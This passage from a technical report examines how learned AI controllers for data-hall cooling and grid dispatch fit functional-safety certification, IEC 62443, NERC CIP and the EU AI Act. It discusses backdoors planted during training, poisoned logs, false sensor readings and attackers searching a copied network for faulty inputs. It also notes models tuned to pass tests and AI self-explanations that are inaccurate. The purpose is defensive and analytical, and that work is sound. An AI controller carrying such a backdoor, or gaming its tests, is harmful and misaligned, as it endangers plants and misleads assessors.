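National rules are less advanced. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC, the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of 2026. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM said in August that NERC's first phase would not set minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expected in 2027.

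Ride-through rules address disconnections like those in Virginia. They would not prevent the swings in the price model, because a site that cuts its cooling in response to a higher price stays connected. To prevent those swings, grid operators would need to limit how much load can respond to one signal or run one vendor's policy, and how fast that load may change.

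## Why learned controllers are hard to certify

In functional-safety certification, an independent assessor examines the evidence that a safety function will work when needed. Learned software fits this process badly. The usual reason, given in a webinar notice from Reynolds & Moore (June 2026), is that existing standards were not designed for AI's "non-deterministic, adaptive, and data-driven nature". In some senses of the word, though, a trained network is as deterministic as a PLC program.

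### Four meanings of "deterministic"

The word can mean any of the following:

1. The same input always gives the same output.
2. Every calculation finishes within a known time.
3. Tests at some points reliably predict the behaviour between them.
4. The behaviour stays the same over time.

A frozen network, whose weights no longer change, can easily meet the first two. It performs the same multiplications and additions for every set of readings, so its running time hardly varies. Engineers may have to turn off random choices in the policy and fix the order in which a parallel processor adds numbers. MPC can do worse on the second meaning because its solver may need many more steps in some plant states than in others. Capping the number of steps limits the running time, but the solver may then stop before it finds a permitted command.

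The third meaning is the difficult one. Suppose a small frozen network sets the cooling in the invented data hall from the heat load L alone:

command = L − 25 × [max(0, L − 12.3) − 2 × max(0, L − 12.5) + max(0, L − 12.7)].

Each "max" term is one artificial neuron of a common type. An engineer who tests every whole-number load from 0 to 14 units finds that the cooling matches the load exactly. But at a load of 12.5 units, the network always commands only 7.5 units of cooling. The hall then warms by 0.5 °C a minute and goes from 26 °C to its 32 °C limit in 12 minutes.

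A person could write the same formula into a PLC, but a reviewer would ask what the 12.3 was for. A trained network may contain thousands of such numbers, none with a stated purpose. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, notes that AI models are often deterministic, although their output can seem probabilistic. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report's text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

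A controller that explores does not fit the first meaning, and one that retrains does not fit the fourth. BCOOLER did both. It chose 5 percent of its commands partly at random, and it retrained every day, so repeating Monday's test on Tuesday would have tested different networks.

### What an assessor looks for

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) summarises its third edition. Developers write down what the safety software must do, then trace each requirement through the design, the code and the tests. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry.

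The software also needs a systematic capability rating from 1 to 4, corresponding to the four safety integrity levels (SILs). The rating is a measure of confidence that design faults will not make the safety function fail. Developers earn it by using suitable methods, which are stricter at higher ratings. A good operating record cannot simply replace these methods.

| Evidence | PLC program | Trained network |
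|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Written statements of what the program must do | Training data and a reward take the place of many of them |
| Traceability | Each requirement leads to particular code and tests | No identifiable group of weights carries out a given requirement |
| Structural coverage | Tests exercise every branch of the code | Usually no branches, so a single test can run all the code |
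| Separate protections | Engineers can test the response to each hazard separately | Extra training data for one hazard can change the response to another |
| Cycle time | Engineers can establish a maximum | The same |

The coverage figure is the most misleading of these. A single test of the small network above runs every line of its code, which would count as 100 percent coverage, but it doesn't show how the network behaves at a load of 12.5 units. Testing every combination of inputs instead is impractical for a large controller. With ten values for each of BCOOLER's 50 readings, it would take 10⁵⁰ tests.

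TR 5469 reviews each method in the software part of IEC 61508 and finds that many still apply. Assessors can examine the libraries that do the network's arithmetic much as they would other software, but most of the difficulty is in the trained model.

### IEC 61508, TR 5469 and TS 22440

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry in the standard's table of design techniques is narrower. It concerns AI for fault correction and gives little guidance on a network that chooses cooling setpoints. A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to justify it.

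A third edition is close. Voting closed on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from Britain's standards body, uses three classes that TR 5469 introduced:

- Class I software can meet existing functional-safety standards. A simple linear model whose parameters engineers can check may qualify.
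- Class II software cannot fully meet them, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III software has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep networks usually belong in Class II or III.

The draft covers Class I, but covers Class II only in combination with TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. It also allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer for running a neural network that has no safety rating.

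TR 5469 also sorts AI by its role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system, either making decisions or only supporting them, for example with diagnostics |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no part in it and cannot affect it, because of separation and limits on its behaviour |

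An energy-saving controller can belong at Level C rather than Level D, because TR 5469 gives, as an example of Level C, a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act (the demand rate). The invented hall's controller increased the demand rate tenfold when it raised the normal temperature from 26 to 28 °C. TR 5469's example classification allows learning during operation only at Level D, so a controller that retrains on the running plant and also changes the demand rate would not fit. The classification is guidance, however, and an assessor could accept a different argument.

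TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Engineers should use its first part together with the existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body DIN. That part, like the volume of examples, is listed as a project rather than a published document. In a talk abstract, the safety consultancy exida acknowledges that bringing AI into safety systems is taking longer than people expected, and asks whether the proposed methods are suitable or whether crucial ones are still missing.

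### How much testing would be enough

Operating experience might seem a way around missing requirements. If a controller fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n.

A safety function would need 30 demands without a failure to support even the weakest SIL 1 claim, a 0.1 probability of failure per demand. SIL 2, 3 and 4 would need 300, 3,000 and 30,000. A single failure in n demands raises the upper bound on this probability from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

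For a controller that runs all the time, engineers measure dangerous failures per hour. The lowest rate they may assume for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours. To show that a learned controller fails no more often than that, its owner would need 300,000 hours of operation, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. A hundred sites could collect those hours in about four months, but only if they all ran the same version under representative conditions.

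Daily retraining makes it almost impossible to show from operating data that a controller rarely issues bad commands. A controller that decides every five minutes makes only 288 decisions before the next version replaces it. Even if none of them is bad, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of bad commands is about 1 percent, or three a day. The true bound is higher, because this calculation assumes that decisions are independent, and consecutive decisions in a plant whose state changes slowly are not.

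Simulation provides more trials, but as the Darmstadt factory's policy showed, their value depends on the simulator. Random trials are also a poor measure of how vulnerable a controller is to attack. In the small network, the faulty range covers 0.4 units out of 14, so a random test would hit it about once in 35 tries. A fault that depended on several readings at once would be as hard to find by chance as a backdoor trigger, but an attacker with a copy of the network could search for it directly.

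### What happens when the controller changes

Freezing a controller keeps it identical to the version that was tested, but the plant still changes. In data drift, the readings move away from those in the training data, for example because a technician has fitted a sensor with a different offset. In concept drift, the same readings require a different command, perhaps because a chiller has become less efficient. Lademann and colleagues warn that gradual wear and new equipment may require engineers to adapt the simulator, retrain the policy and search again for good training settings.

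TR 5469 recommends a "model change protocol", written during the original safety planning, that lists the events that could trigger a change and what engineers must do in each case. For a cooling controller, it might have these steps:

1. Engineers freeze the new version. They store its weights with the software, input scaling, limits and random seeds, because a change to any of these can alter a command.
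2. They record which data trained it, which records they excluded, and which sensors technicians replaced or recalibrated during that period.
3. They run the old and new versions on the same regression scenarios, including every past failure, and explain any large difference.
4. The new version runs in shadow: it receives live readings and proposes commands, but the old version controls the plant.
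5. The new version takes over a few machines or one site, and engineers wait through a set period before extending it.
6. The old version stays ready to run, with written conditions for going back to it.

IEC lists new requirements on regression testing among the main changes in the third edition of IEC 61508. When engineers modify ordinary software, they can concentrate their tests on the parts affected. Retraining a learned controller can change every weight, so they have to run the full set of test scenarios each time. They should also keep some scenarios secret from whoever trains the controller. Otherwise, after dozens of retraining rounds, a version may pass because its developers have tuned it to the tests.

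Shadow running doesn't test the effects of the new version's commands, because those commands are never carried out. Suppose the new version always commands 1 unit less cooling than the hall needs. During shadow running, the old version holds the hall at 26 °C, and the log shows only a steady difference of 1 unit. If the new version were in control, the hall would warm by 0.1 °C a minute and reach the limit in an hour. Engineers can test for this in a simulator before the staged release, if it represents the plant well enough.

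Rolling back to an earlier version of the controller can also fail. If staff have replaced a chiller since that version last ran, that version may be wrong for the current plant, and the conventional fallback controller is the safer choice.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what changed. A controller with new weights counts as a new controller, so its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero unless someone can show that the old results still apply. Installing a new chiller while keeping the same weights doesn't affect proofs about the network's output, but it invalidates tests of how the plant responds. A new sensor can also invalidate those tests, even if the software is unchanged. The protocol therefore has to cover maintenance as well as retraining.

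### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification replaces sampled tests with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. For the small network, a program can split the range of loads into four pieces at 12.3, 12.5 and 12.7 units. Within each piece, the command follows a straight line, so checking the ends of the pieces is enough to find the bad command of 7.5 units.

The work can grow very quickly with the network's size, because each neuron of this type is either on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. At a million combinations a second, 20 neurons would take about a second and 50 would take 36 years. Practical programs avoid most of this work by calculating upper and lower limits that cover many combinations at once, the same kind of limits used to certify a policy against false readings. For loads between 12.3 and 12.7 units, the simplest version of this method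 puts the small network's command between 2.3 and 22.7 units, although the true range is 7.5 to 12.7.

In 2017, a program called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, but some of the proofs took hours. Later programs are much faster. The difficulty depends on the range of inputs and the property being proved, as well as the number of neurons. BCOOLER would have been harder to verify than a single network of the same size, because its command came from ten networks and a search through about 100,000 candidates.

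TR 5469 considers formal proof possible for parts of an AI application but "hardly possible" for the whole. Someone must also choose which property to prove, such as "cooling is never more than 1 unit below the load". A proof about the network alone does not cover the plant it controls.

### Certifying something simpler

Another approach is distillation, which trains a simpler program to copy the network's decisions. Naug and colleagues distilled cooling policies for a simulated supercomputer into decision trees, partly to help operators validate them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, so engineers can translate it into PLC code and test every branch.

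The earlier policy for the hall ran only the first cooling stage whenever the load reading was 9 units or less. A tree could have exposed this, because a reviewer would see that the branch never checks the temperature. But a tree with 20 levels of questions can have more than a million endings, too many to review by hand. Engineers also have to assess the tree itself, because tests of the network do not carry over to it. The tree may behave differently from the network in rare conditions, and even a perfect copy would repeat the network's mistakes.

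Naug and colleagues also trained language models to imitate the policy and explain their actions. These explanations may help operators, but they are weak evidence for an assessor. TR 5469 warns that a system's account of its decisions can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete.

The most practical option at present is to certify only the safety envelope and the fallback, as runtime assurance allows. The learned controller can then change without a new certificate, provided it cannot alter the certified parts or invalidate the assumptions behind them. The demand rate is one of those assumptions, so the owner of the invented hall would have to fix the highest normal temperature that the controller may choose. The certificate would not cover efficiency or wear caused by permitted commands.

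Limits on retraining that are approved in advance can preserve some of the evidence for the learned controller itself. Suppose the approved version reads only the hall's temperature, and a separate program keeps every retrained version's command within 1 unit of what the approved version would choose. At worst, a retrained version provides 1 unit less cooling than the approved version would, which has the same effect as 1 unit of extra heat. If engineers have proved that the approved version prevents overheating under any varying load up to 13 units, every later version will prevent it under any varying load up to 12 units.

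The bound has to be measured from the approved version rather than the previous day's, as with limits on a refitted plant model. It also restricts how much the controller can gain from retraining. Once the plant has changed so much that the approved version no longer suits it, engineers have to collect the evidence again and approve a new version.

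## How IEC 62443, NERC CIP and the EU AI Act apply

A learned controller that plays no part in a safety function can still be subject to cybersecurity or AI rules. IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems, and it binds companies mainly through contracts. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies that run the high-voltage grid. The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A controller that only cools a data hall may fall outside both CIP and the high-risk class.

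### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 has separate parts for plant owners, service companies and product suppliers. The owner first divides the control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. Part 3-2 (IEC, 2020) requires a risk assessment and a target security level for each zone and conduit. The level describes the kind of attacker the protection should withstand.

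| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | As at level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

Suppose the example data hall's learned controller runs in a vendor's cloud. The PLC and its sensors form one zone, the cloud forms another, and the link between them is a conduit. If the PLC's zone has a target security level of 3 but the cloud reaches only level 2, the owner has to protect the conduit, for example with an on-site gateway that accepts only cooling commands between 0 and 14 units. The gateway would still accept a command of zero, so the hall also needs its safety envelope.

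Part 3-3 of IEC 62443 (IEC, 2013) sets detailed requirements for whole systems under seven headings, including user authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow. These requirements concern the computers and networks, so a learned policy that cuts the cooling because of a slightly false reading could still run on equipment that meets security level 4.

Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 covers product development. Suppliers must analyse threats, test their products against them, check components from other companies, handle reported vulnerabilities and issue security updates. A careful supplier would include poisoned logs and malicious simulators in the threat analysis, but no clause specifically requires this.

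### Predetermined outputs under attack

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 include a requirement with the title "deterministic output". If an attack prevents normal operation, the system must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state. The usual choices are to switch the output off, hold the last good value or use a fixed value chosen in advance. For the invented hall at 26 °C with a heat load of 10 units, the results would be:

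| Predetermined state | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooling off | The hall reaches its 32 °C limit in six minutes |
| Cooling held at 10 units | The temperature is steady, but if the load rises to 13 units the hall reaches the limit in 20 minutes |
| Cooling fixed at 14 units | The hall cools by 0.4 °C a minute, to 2 °C after an hour |

None of these is suitable for long, so the PLC should use one only until its fallback controller takes over.

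A more serious weakness is that the requirement applies only when normal operation fails. When a policy acts on false readings, its software detects no failure, so nothing triggers the predetermined state.

Other requirements help a little. Components must check the syntax, length and content of inputs that affect control, but a plausible false reading passes an ordinary check of this kind. Components must also be able to detect unauthorised changes to software. An owner can apply this integrity check to a file of model weights, but it does not reveal a backdoor that the supplier trained into them. The published parts have no specific requirements for where training data comes from, whether a simulator is trustworthy or who approves a retrained model. A draft European amendment to Part 4-2, IEC (2026), would change the requirements on software integrity, input validation and deterministic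 output.

### NERC CIP and the 15-minute test

CIP is mandatory for companies that NERC has registered as owners, operators or users of the bulk electric system, roughly the power lines at 100 kilovolts or more and the larger power stations. In the United States, fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

The main NERC CIP rules apply to a computer if its failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. The 15 minutes are counted from when the computer does something wrong or fails to act when needed, not from when an intruder got in. The rules apply even if spare grid equipment would take over.

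A learned controller that adjusts generators every five minutes meets this test, because it issues three sets of commands in 15 minutes. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand usually doesn't. A program that can do no worse than shorten a transformer's life from 20 years to three doesn't either, because the damage takes far longer than 15 minutes.

The computer that trains a policy would usually fall outside CIP too, because a change there has no effect until someone installs the new weights. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor in the policy during training and wait for the owner to install it on a computer that CIP covers. Owners can guard against this by voluntarily applying CIP controls to the training computer.

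Companies then rate their systems by the damage that could result.

| Impact rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that coordinate reliability across a region or balance at least 3,000 megawatts of generation |
| Medium | Shared control systems at power stations of at least 1,500 megawatts, 500-kilovolt substations, automatic load shedding of at least 300 megawatts |
| Low | The rest of the bulk electric system |

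High- and medium-impact systems have the strictest rules on access. Owners must put networked systems inside an electronic perimeter, route remote users through an intermediate computer with multi-factor authentication, and be able to see and cut off a supplier's remote sessions. These rules are hard to apply to a controller in a vendor's cloud because they were written for owners who know where the equipment is and who has access to it.

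Owners must also authorise and document software changes and check that security controls still work afterwards. For high-impact systems, they must first test most changes outside the live system, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. CIP does not specify whether new weights count as a software change. If they do, a controller that retrains daily needs a new approval every day. Otherwise, its behaviour can change completely without any change to its approved software.

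Owners need a purchasing plan that covers suppliers' security incidents and vulnerabilities, and they must verify where software comes from and whether anyone has altered it. This verification, like IEC 62443's integrity check, would not reveal a backdoor that the supplier itself built in. Owners of low-impact systems have much lighter duties, such as basic access controls and an incident plan.

### What CIP leaves out

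Most buildings, data centres and local distribution equipment fall outside CIP because they are not part of the bulk electric system. The data centres that disconnected in Virginia in July 2024 removed about 1,500 megawatts of load, which is the threshold for a medium-impact power station. They had no CIP duties for the controls that disconnected them because they were electricity customers. The standards that FERC has ordered for large computing loads mainly cover connecting such sites to the grid.

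NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations supports keeping the final decision with human operators. This is advice, which only a new or revised standard could make mandatory. The 2025 ERCOT paper mentioned earlier takes a similar position. Neither document would stop a grid company that meets the existing CIP rules from letting a learned controller act directly.

### When the EU AI Act counts a controller as high-risk

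The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. A data-centre company that builds and uses its own cooling controller is both provider and deployer.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

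The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds the condition that the user must be a company or public body that a member state has formally identified as critical. These can include providers of data-centre services, district heating and cooling companies, electricity distributors, and companies that coordinate customers' demand. CIP leaves out most of the distributors and companies that coordinate demand.

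The draft counts an AI system as a safety component in critical infrastructure if it detects dangerous conditions, prevents or limits physical harm, or supervises another safety system. A learned monitor that triggers a safe stop would qualify. So would some programs that detect worn parts, if undetected wear could directly lead to physical harm. Cybersecurity tools do not qualify, and neither do systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs.

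Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. A program that detects anomalies on an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but a program that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check is not. A provider whose product does both would struggle to classify it from these examples.

### Efficiency optimisers

Whether an efficiency optimiser is high-risk depends partly on an amendment from July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It made three relevant changes:

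1. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component without one is still a safety component if its failure would endanger them.
2. AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation are not safety components.
3. Despite this exclusion, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

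A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by describing a controller as an energy saver. As worded, however, the third change covers a failure only if it would endanger health and safety as well as the supply. The loss of district heating in a severe winter might do so.

The Commission's draft, which dates from May 2026, before the amendment was final, is more lenient. In its chapter on critical infrastructure, high-risk status depends mainly on whether a system has a direct protective function. For example, the draft does not class an AI forecast of grid imbalances as high-risk. According to the draft, a bad forecast could mislead market players and affect the supply, but the program has no direct link to that harm. By contrast, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes two routes to high-risk status in the Commission's guidance, one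 based on purpose and the other on the consequences of failure.

Annex III is also open to dispute because it refers to systems "intended to be used" as safety components. A provider could claim that it never intended its optimiser to be one, regardless of what happens when the optimiser fails. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

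Under the amended text, the case for classifying an optimiser as high-risk is strongest when it controls equipment directly and nothing else would prevent injury if it failed. The case is weaker when an independent safety system is also in place, because the Commission tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Having a person approve each command does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

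### What Article 15 requires, and when

High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. Article 15 adds accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It has three requirements that bear directly on learned controllers:

- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both its own and those of its surroundings. Providers can achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The fallback controllers and independent trips described earlier would count towards this.
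- If the system keeps learning during operation, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. BCOOLER's first networks had a related problem with their training logs.
- The system must resist attempts to alter its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

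The last requirement covers false sensor readings and backdoors much more directly than IEC 62443 or CIP does. But Article 15 sets no pass/fail threshold, such as the largest sensor error a policy must tolerate. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one had been published, on quality management. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

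The Digital Omnibus also lets a high-risk system count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The product assessment would be a poor substitute if it covered passwords and updates but not poisoned training data.

For systems under point 2 of Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside assessor. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented it in the original one. A controller could therefore retrain within limits set in advance, like the one-unit limit on changes to the approved version in the invented hall.

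The EU AI Act amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as cableways, apply from August 2, 2028. A grace period covers systems already on the market when the rules begin, until their design changes significantly. It is unclear how much retraining would count as such a change.

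### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most specific official advice on AI in OT is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies. Its examples for each Purdue level appeared earlier. It creates no legal requirements, and owners can choose whether to follow it. It has four principles.

**Understand AI.** The agencies list risks such as tampered models, poor sensor data, drift as the plant changes, false alarms, lost manual skills and decisions nobody can explain. They recommend measures such as training people to check an AI system's output against other instruments or their own senses, and to know what to do if that output is wrong.

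Owners should first ask whether the plant needs AI or whether an established technology would do the job. The guidance uses the example of a fictional program that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner sets targets in advance, including 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and limits network traffic and false alarms.

Owners should also control who can see or change their plant data, because a trained model can retain information about operations long after the original readings would have disappeared. They should require suppliers to list the product's software components, give details of where models run, and notify them if the AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection and whether operators can switch off its AI features.

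The agencies want clear responsibilities, regular audits and tests that move from simple simulations to realistic equipment before the system enters production. They acknowledge that current AI standards mostly address office computing rather than OT. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant goes back to a conventional system.

Owners should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and give each AI system its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. Incident plans should cover attacks on the AI system and explain how to bypass or replace it.

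The agencies' advice to limit active control without a human in the loop falls partly under this principle. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to prompt a person to step in.

The word "limit" allows some autonomy, but the guidance does not specify how much. If a person had to approve every set of commands from a controller on a five-minute cycle, they would have to approve 288 sets a day. Google's operators found even recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, and people who approve hundreds of routine commands may stop examining them. Requiring approval only for unusual commands would be more practical, but an attacker could then avoid review by staying within the usual range.

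### Two controllers under every set of rules

Suppose a commercial data-centre company owns the invented data hall. The hall's learned controller runs in a vendor's cloud and, without waiting for human approval, sends a cooling command to the PLC every five minutes to save energy. A hypothetical dispatch controller in a grid operator's control centre also acts without human approval, setting the output of 20,000 megawatts of generation every five minutes to minimise cost while keeping power lines within their limits.

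| | Cooling controller | Dispatch controller |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it | The same |
| NERC CIP, if in the United States | Does not apply, because the hall is an electricity customer | High impact |
| EU AI Act, if in the European Union | Probably not high-risk | Arguably high-risk from December 2027, if the operator is a critical entity |
| Joint guidance | Voluntary, and advises limiting control without a human in the loop | The same |

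Whether the EU AI Act treats the cooling controller as high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. If the servers overheat but a separate system disconnects them before anyone is in danger, the exclusion for optimisers probably applies. Damage to the servers complicates this, because the Act's definition of a safety component mentions property, while the exception for dangerous optimisers mentions only health and safety. A learned detector installed in place of the mechanical thermostat that cuts the servers' power would have a protective purpose, and would probably be high-risk if the company were a critical entity.

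The dispatch controller is harder to classify under the EU AI Act. It keeps line flows within limits, which a regulator could see as a safety function, and a widespread blackout would endanger people. Its provider could call it a cost optimiser and point to the protective relays underneath, but would be unwise to rely on the exclusion without evidence that the relays and operators could contain a failure.

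In the United States, CIP would require the grid operator to control access to the dispatch computer, approve changes to its software and check its suppliers. It would not require the operator to test how the policy responds to false readings. CIP would not apply to the cooling controller, even if the same vendor ran identical copies in a thousand halls, because each hall would still be a separate electricity customer.

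## Whether learned controllers are easier to attack than PLC logic

A learned controller usually gives attackers more ways into a plant, but it adds little for an intruder who can already rewrite the PLC's logic. Most of the learned controllers described so far sit on top of conventional control instead of replacing it, so the useful question is what an attacker can do with the learned controller present that the same access would not allow without it.

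### Four positions in the data hall

Suppose the PLC in the invented data hall runs the proportional controller, which uses only the temperature reading. The owner then lets the two-stage policy described earlier set the cooling command instead. That policy also reads the heat load, and it runs in a vendor's cloud. The hall is at 26 °C with a load of 10 units, and there is no safety envelope.

| What the attacker controls | Proportional controller alone | With the learned policy in charge |
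|---|---|---|
| The PLC's program | No cooling, 32 °C in six minutes | The same |
| The temperature reading, held at 21 °C | No cooling, 32 °C in six minutes | 9 units of cooling, 32 °C in an hour |
| The heat-load reading, 1 unit too low | No effect | 9 units of cooling, 32 °C in an hour |
| The vendor's cloud | No such connection | No cooling, 32 °C in six minutes |

The learned policy makes no difference to an attacker who controls the PLC, and it slows an attack through the temperature sensor because the policy's first stage always runs. But it makes attacks through the load sensor dangerous, when they would otherwise be harmless, and it gives the vendor's cloud as much control over the cooling as the PLC's own program has.

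In relative terms, a learned controller adds the most risk at plants that have protected their conventional equipment well. Suppose intruders have a 2 percent chance each year of reaching the PLC directly, and the vendor's link gives them an independent 1 percent chance of taking over the learned controller. The chance of at least one success rises from 2 to 2.98 percent, an increase of about half. If the PLC is open to the internet and the chance of reaching it directly is 20 percent, the total rises only to 20.8 percent.

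### Component by component

| Part | Who can reach it | What changing it does in a conventional loop | What a learned controller adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | People on site, intruders on the control network | Shifts the command, usually through one or two readings | Dozens of readings can shift the command, and small errors can combine |
| Logic or weights | Engineers with programming access, plus the supplier in the case of weights | Gives full control of the equipment | New weights can issue any command the PLC accepts |
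| Engineering tools | Staff, contractors, anyone who takes over their workstations | Rewrites logic, alarms and limits | A second set of tools, for models, costs and constraints |
| Data stores | Operators, analysts, often business staff | Falsifies records but usually moves no equipment | Altered records can change later commands if the controller trains on them |
| Training pipeline | Developers, cloud providers, simulator suppliers | Does not exist | Can plant a backdoor |
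| Remote links | Vendors and maintenance contractors | Allows remote changes, though owners can close the link between visits | A permanent link if the controller runs off site |

Learned controllers add new exposure to attack mainly through data stores, training and remote links. Conventional plants also have archives and remote access, but an archive that nobody treats as part of the control system can become part of it when a controller starts to learn from the archived data.

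### The case for a larger attack surface

Attackers already commonly get in through remote links. In *Launched* (2026), a summary of its annual report, the industrial security company Dragos says that 73 percent of its incident-response cases involved stolen credentials for remote-access systems, and that 81 percent of its assessments found poor separation between business and control networks. Dragos sells security services and its clients are not a random sample, but the figures suggest that many owners would struggle to defend another permanent connection.

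New suppliers add to the problem. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), the chief executive of Dragos, warns that pressure from boards and investors is shortening tests and reducing scrutiny of new vendors. A shared supplier can also spread one weakness across many sites. After attacks on American water utilities in July 2026, the FBI and EPA noted in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that third parties had provided several victims with similar network setups, which may have let the attackers repeat their successes. A vendor that runs one policy in hundreds of buildings would create the same kind of risk.

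Changes to weights are also harder to interpret than changes to logic. At one American site, intruders loaded a PLC program that preserved the logic for downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits, according to the FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). An engineer could compare that program with a trusted copy, find the added instructions and work out what they did. If someone alters a neural network, the same comparison shows that the file has changed but not how the controller will now behave. If the controller retrains every day, its weights change anyway, so a changed file is not a sign of tampering.

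Readable PLC logic helps defenders only if someone checks it. At least one organisation told the FBI about modified programs after noticing discrepancies at several sites. But in July the agencies issued new guidance on finding malicious changes inside reusable blocks of PLC code, which engineers may not inspect each time they use them.

A learned controller could also help intruders who never tamper with it. Dragos reports that groups it tracks have moved from gaining access to mapping control loops. Between March and July 2025, one group, KAMACITE, studied American industrial devices, targeting operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thinks KAMACITE was interested in where commands originate and how they move through a plant. Another group, VOLTZITE, took configuration files and alarm data from engineering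 workstations and investigated what makes processes stop.

A learned controller collects much of that knowledge in one place. Its logs show how the equipment responds to commands, and its constraints show which conditions the operators consider dangerous. If there is a digital twin, an intruder could use it to rehearse an attack. None of the Dragos cases involved the theft of such a model, but stealing one from a vendor's cloud could save an intruder months of mapping, and it would be just as useful for attacking the PLC.

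### The case that little changes

An attacker who can write to a PLC does not need carefully chosen sensor errors. The intruders in the FBI, CISA and NSA advisory, whom the agencies link to Iran, connected to internet-exposed PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the programs, then changed or deleted parts of them. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, and the intruders also manipulated operators' displays. A Dragos analyst told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the process could then become unsafe while everything on the screen looked normal. These intruders achieved stealth against conventional logic, though stealth is sometimes given as a special advantage of attacking a learned controller.

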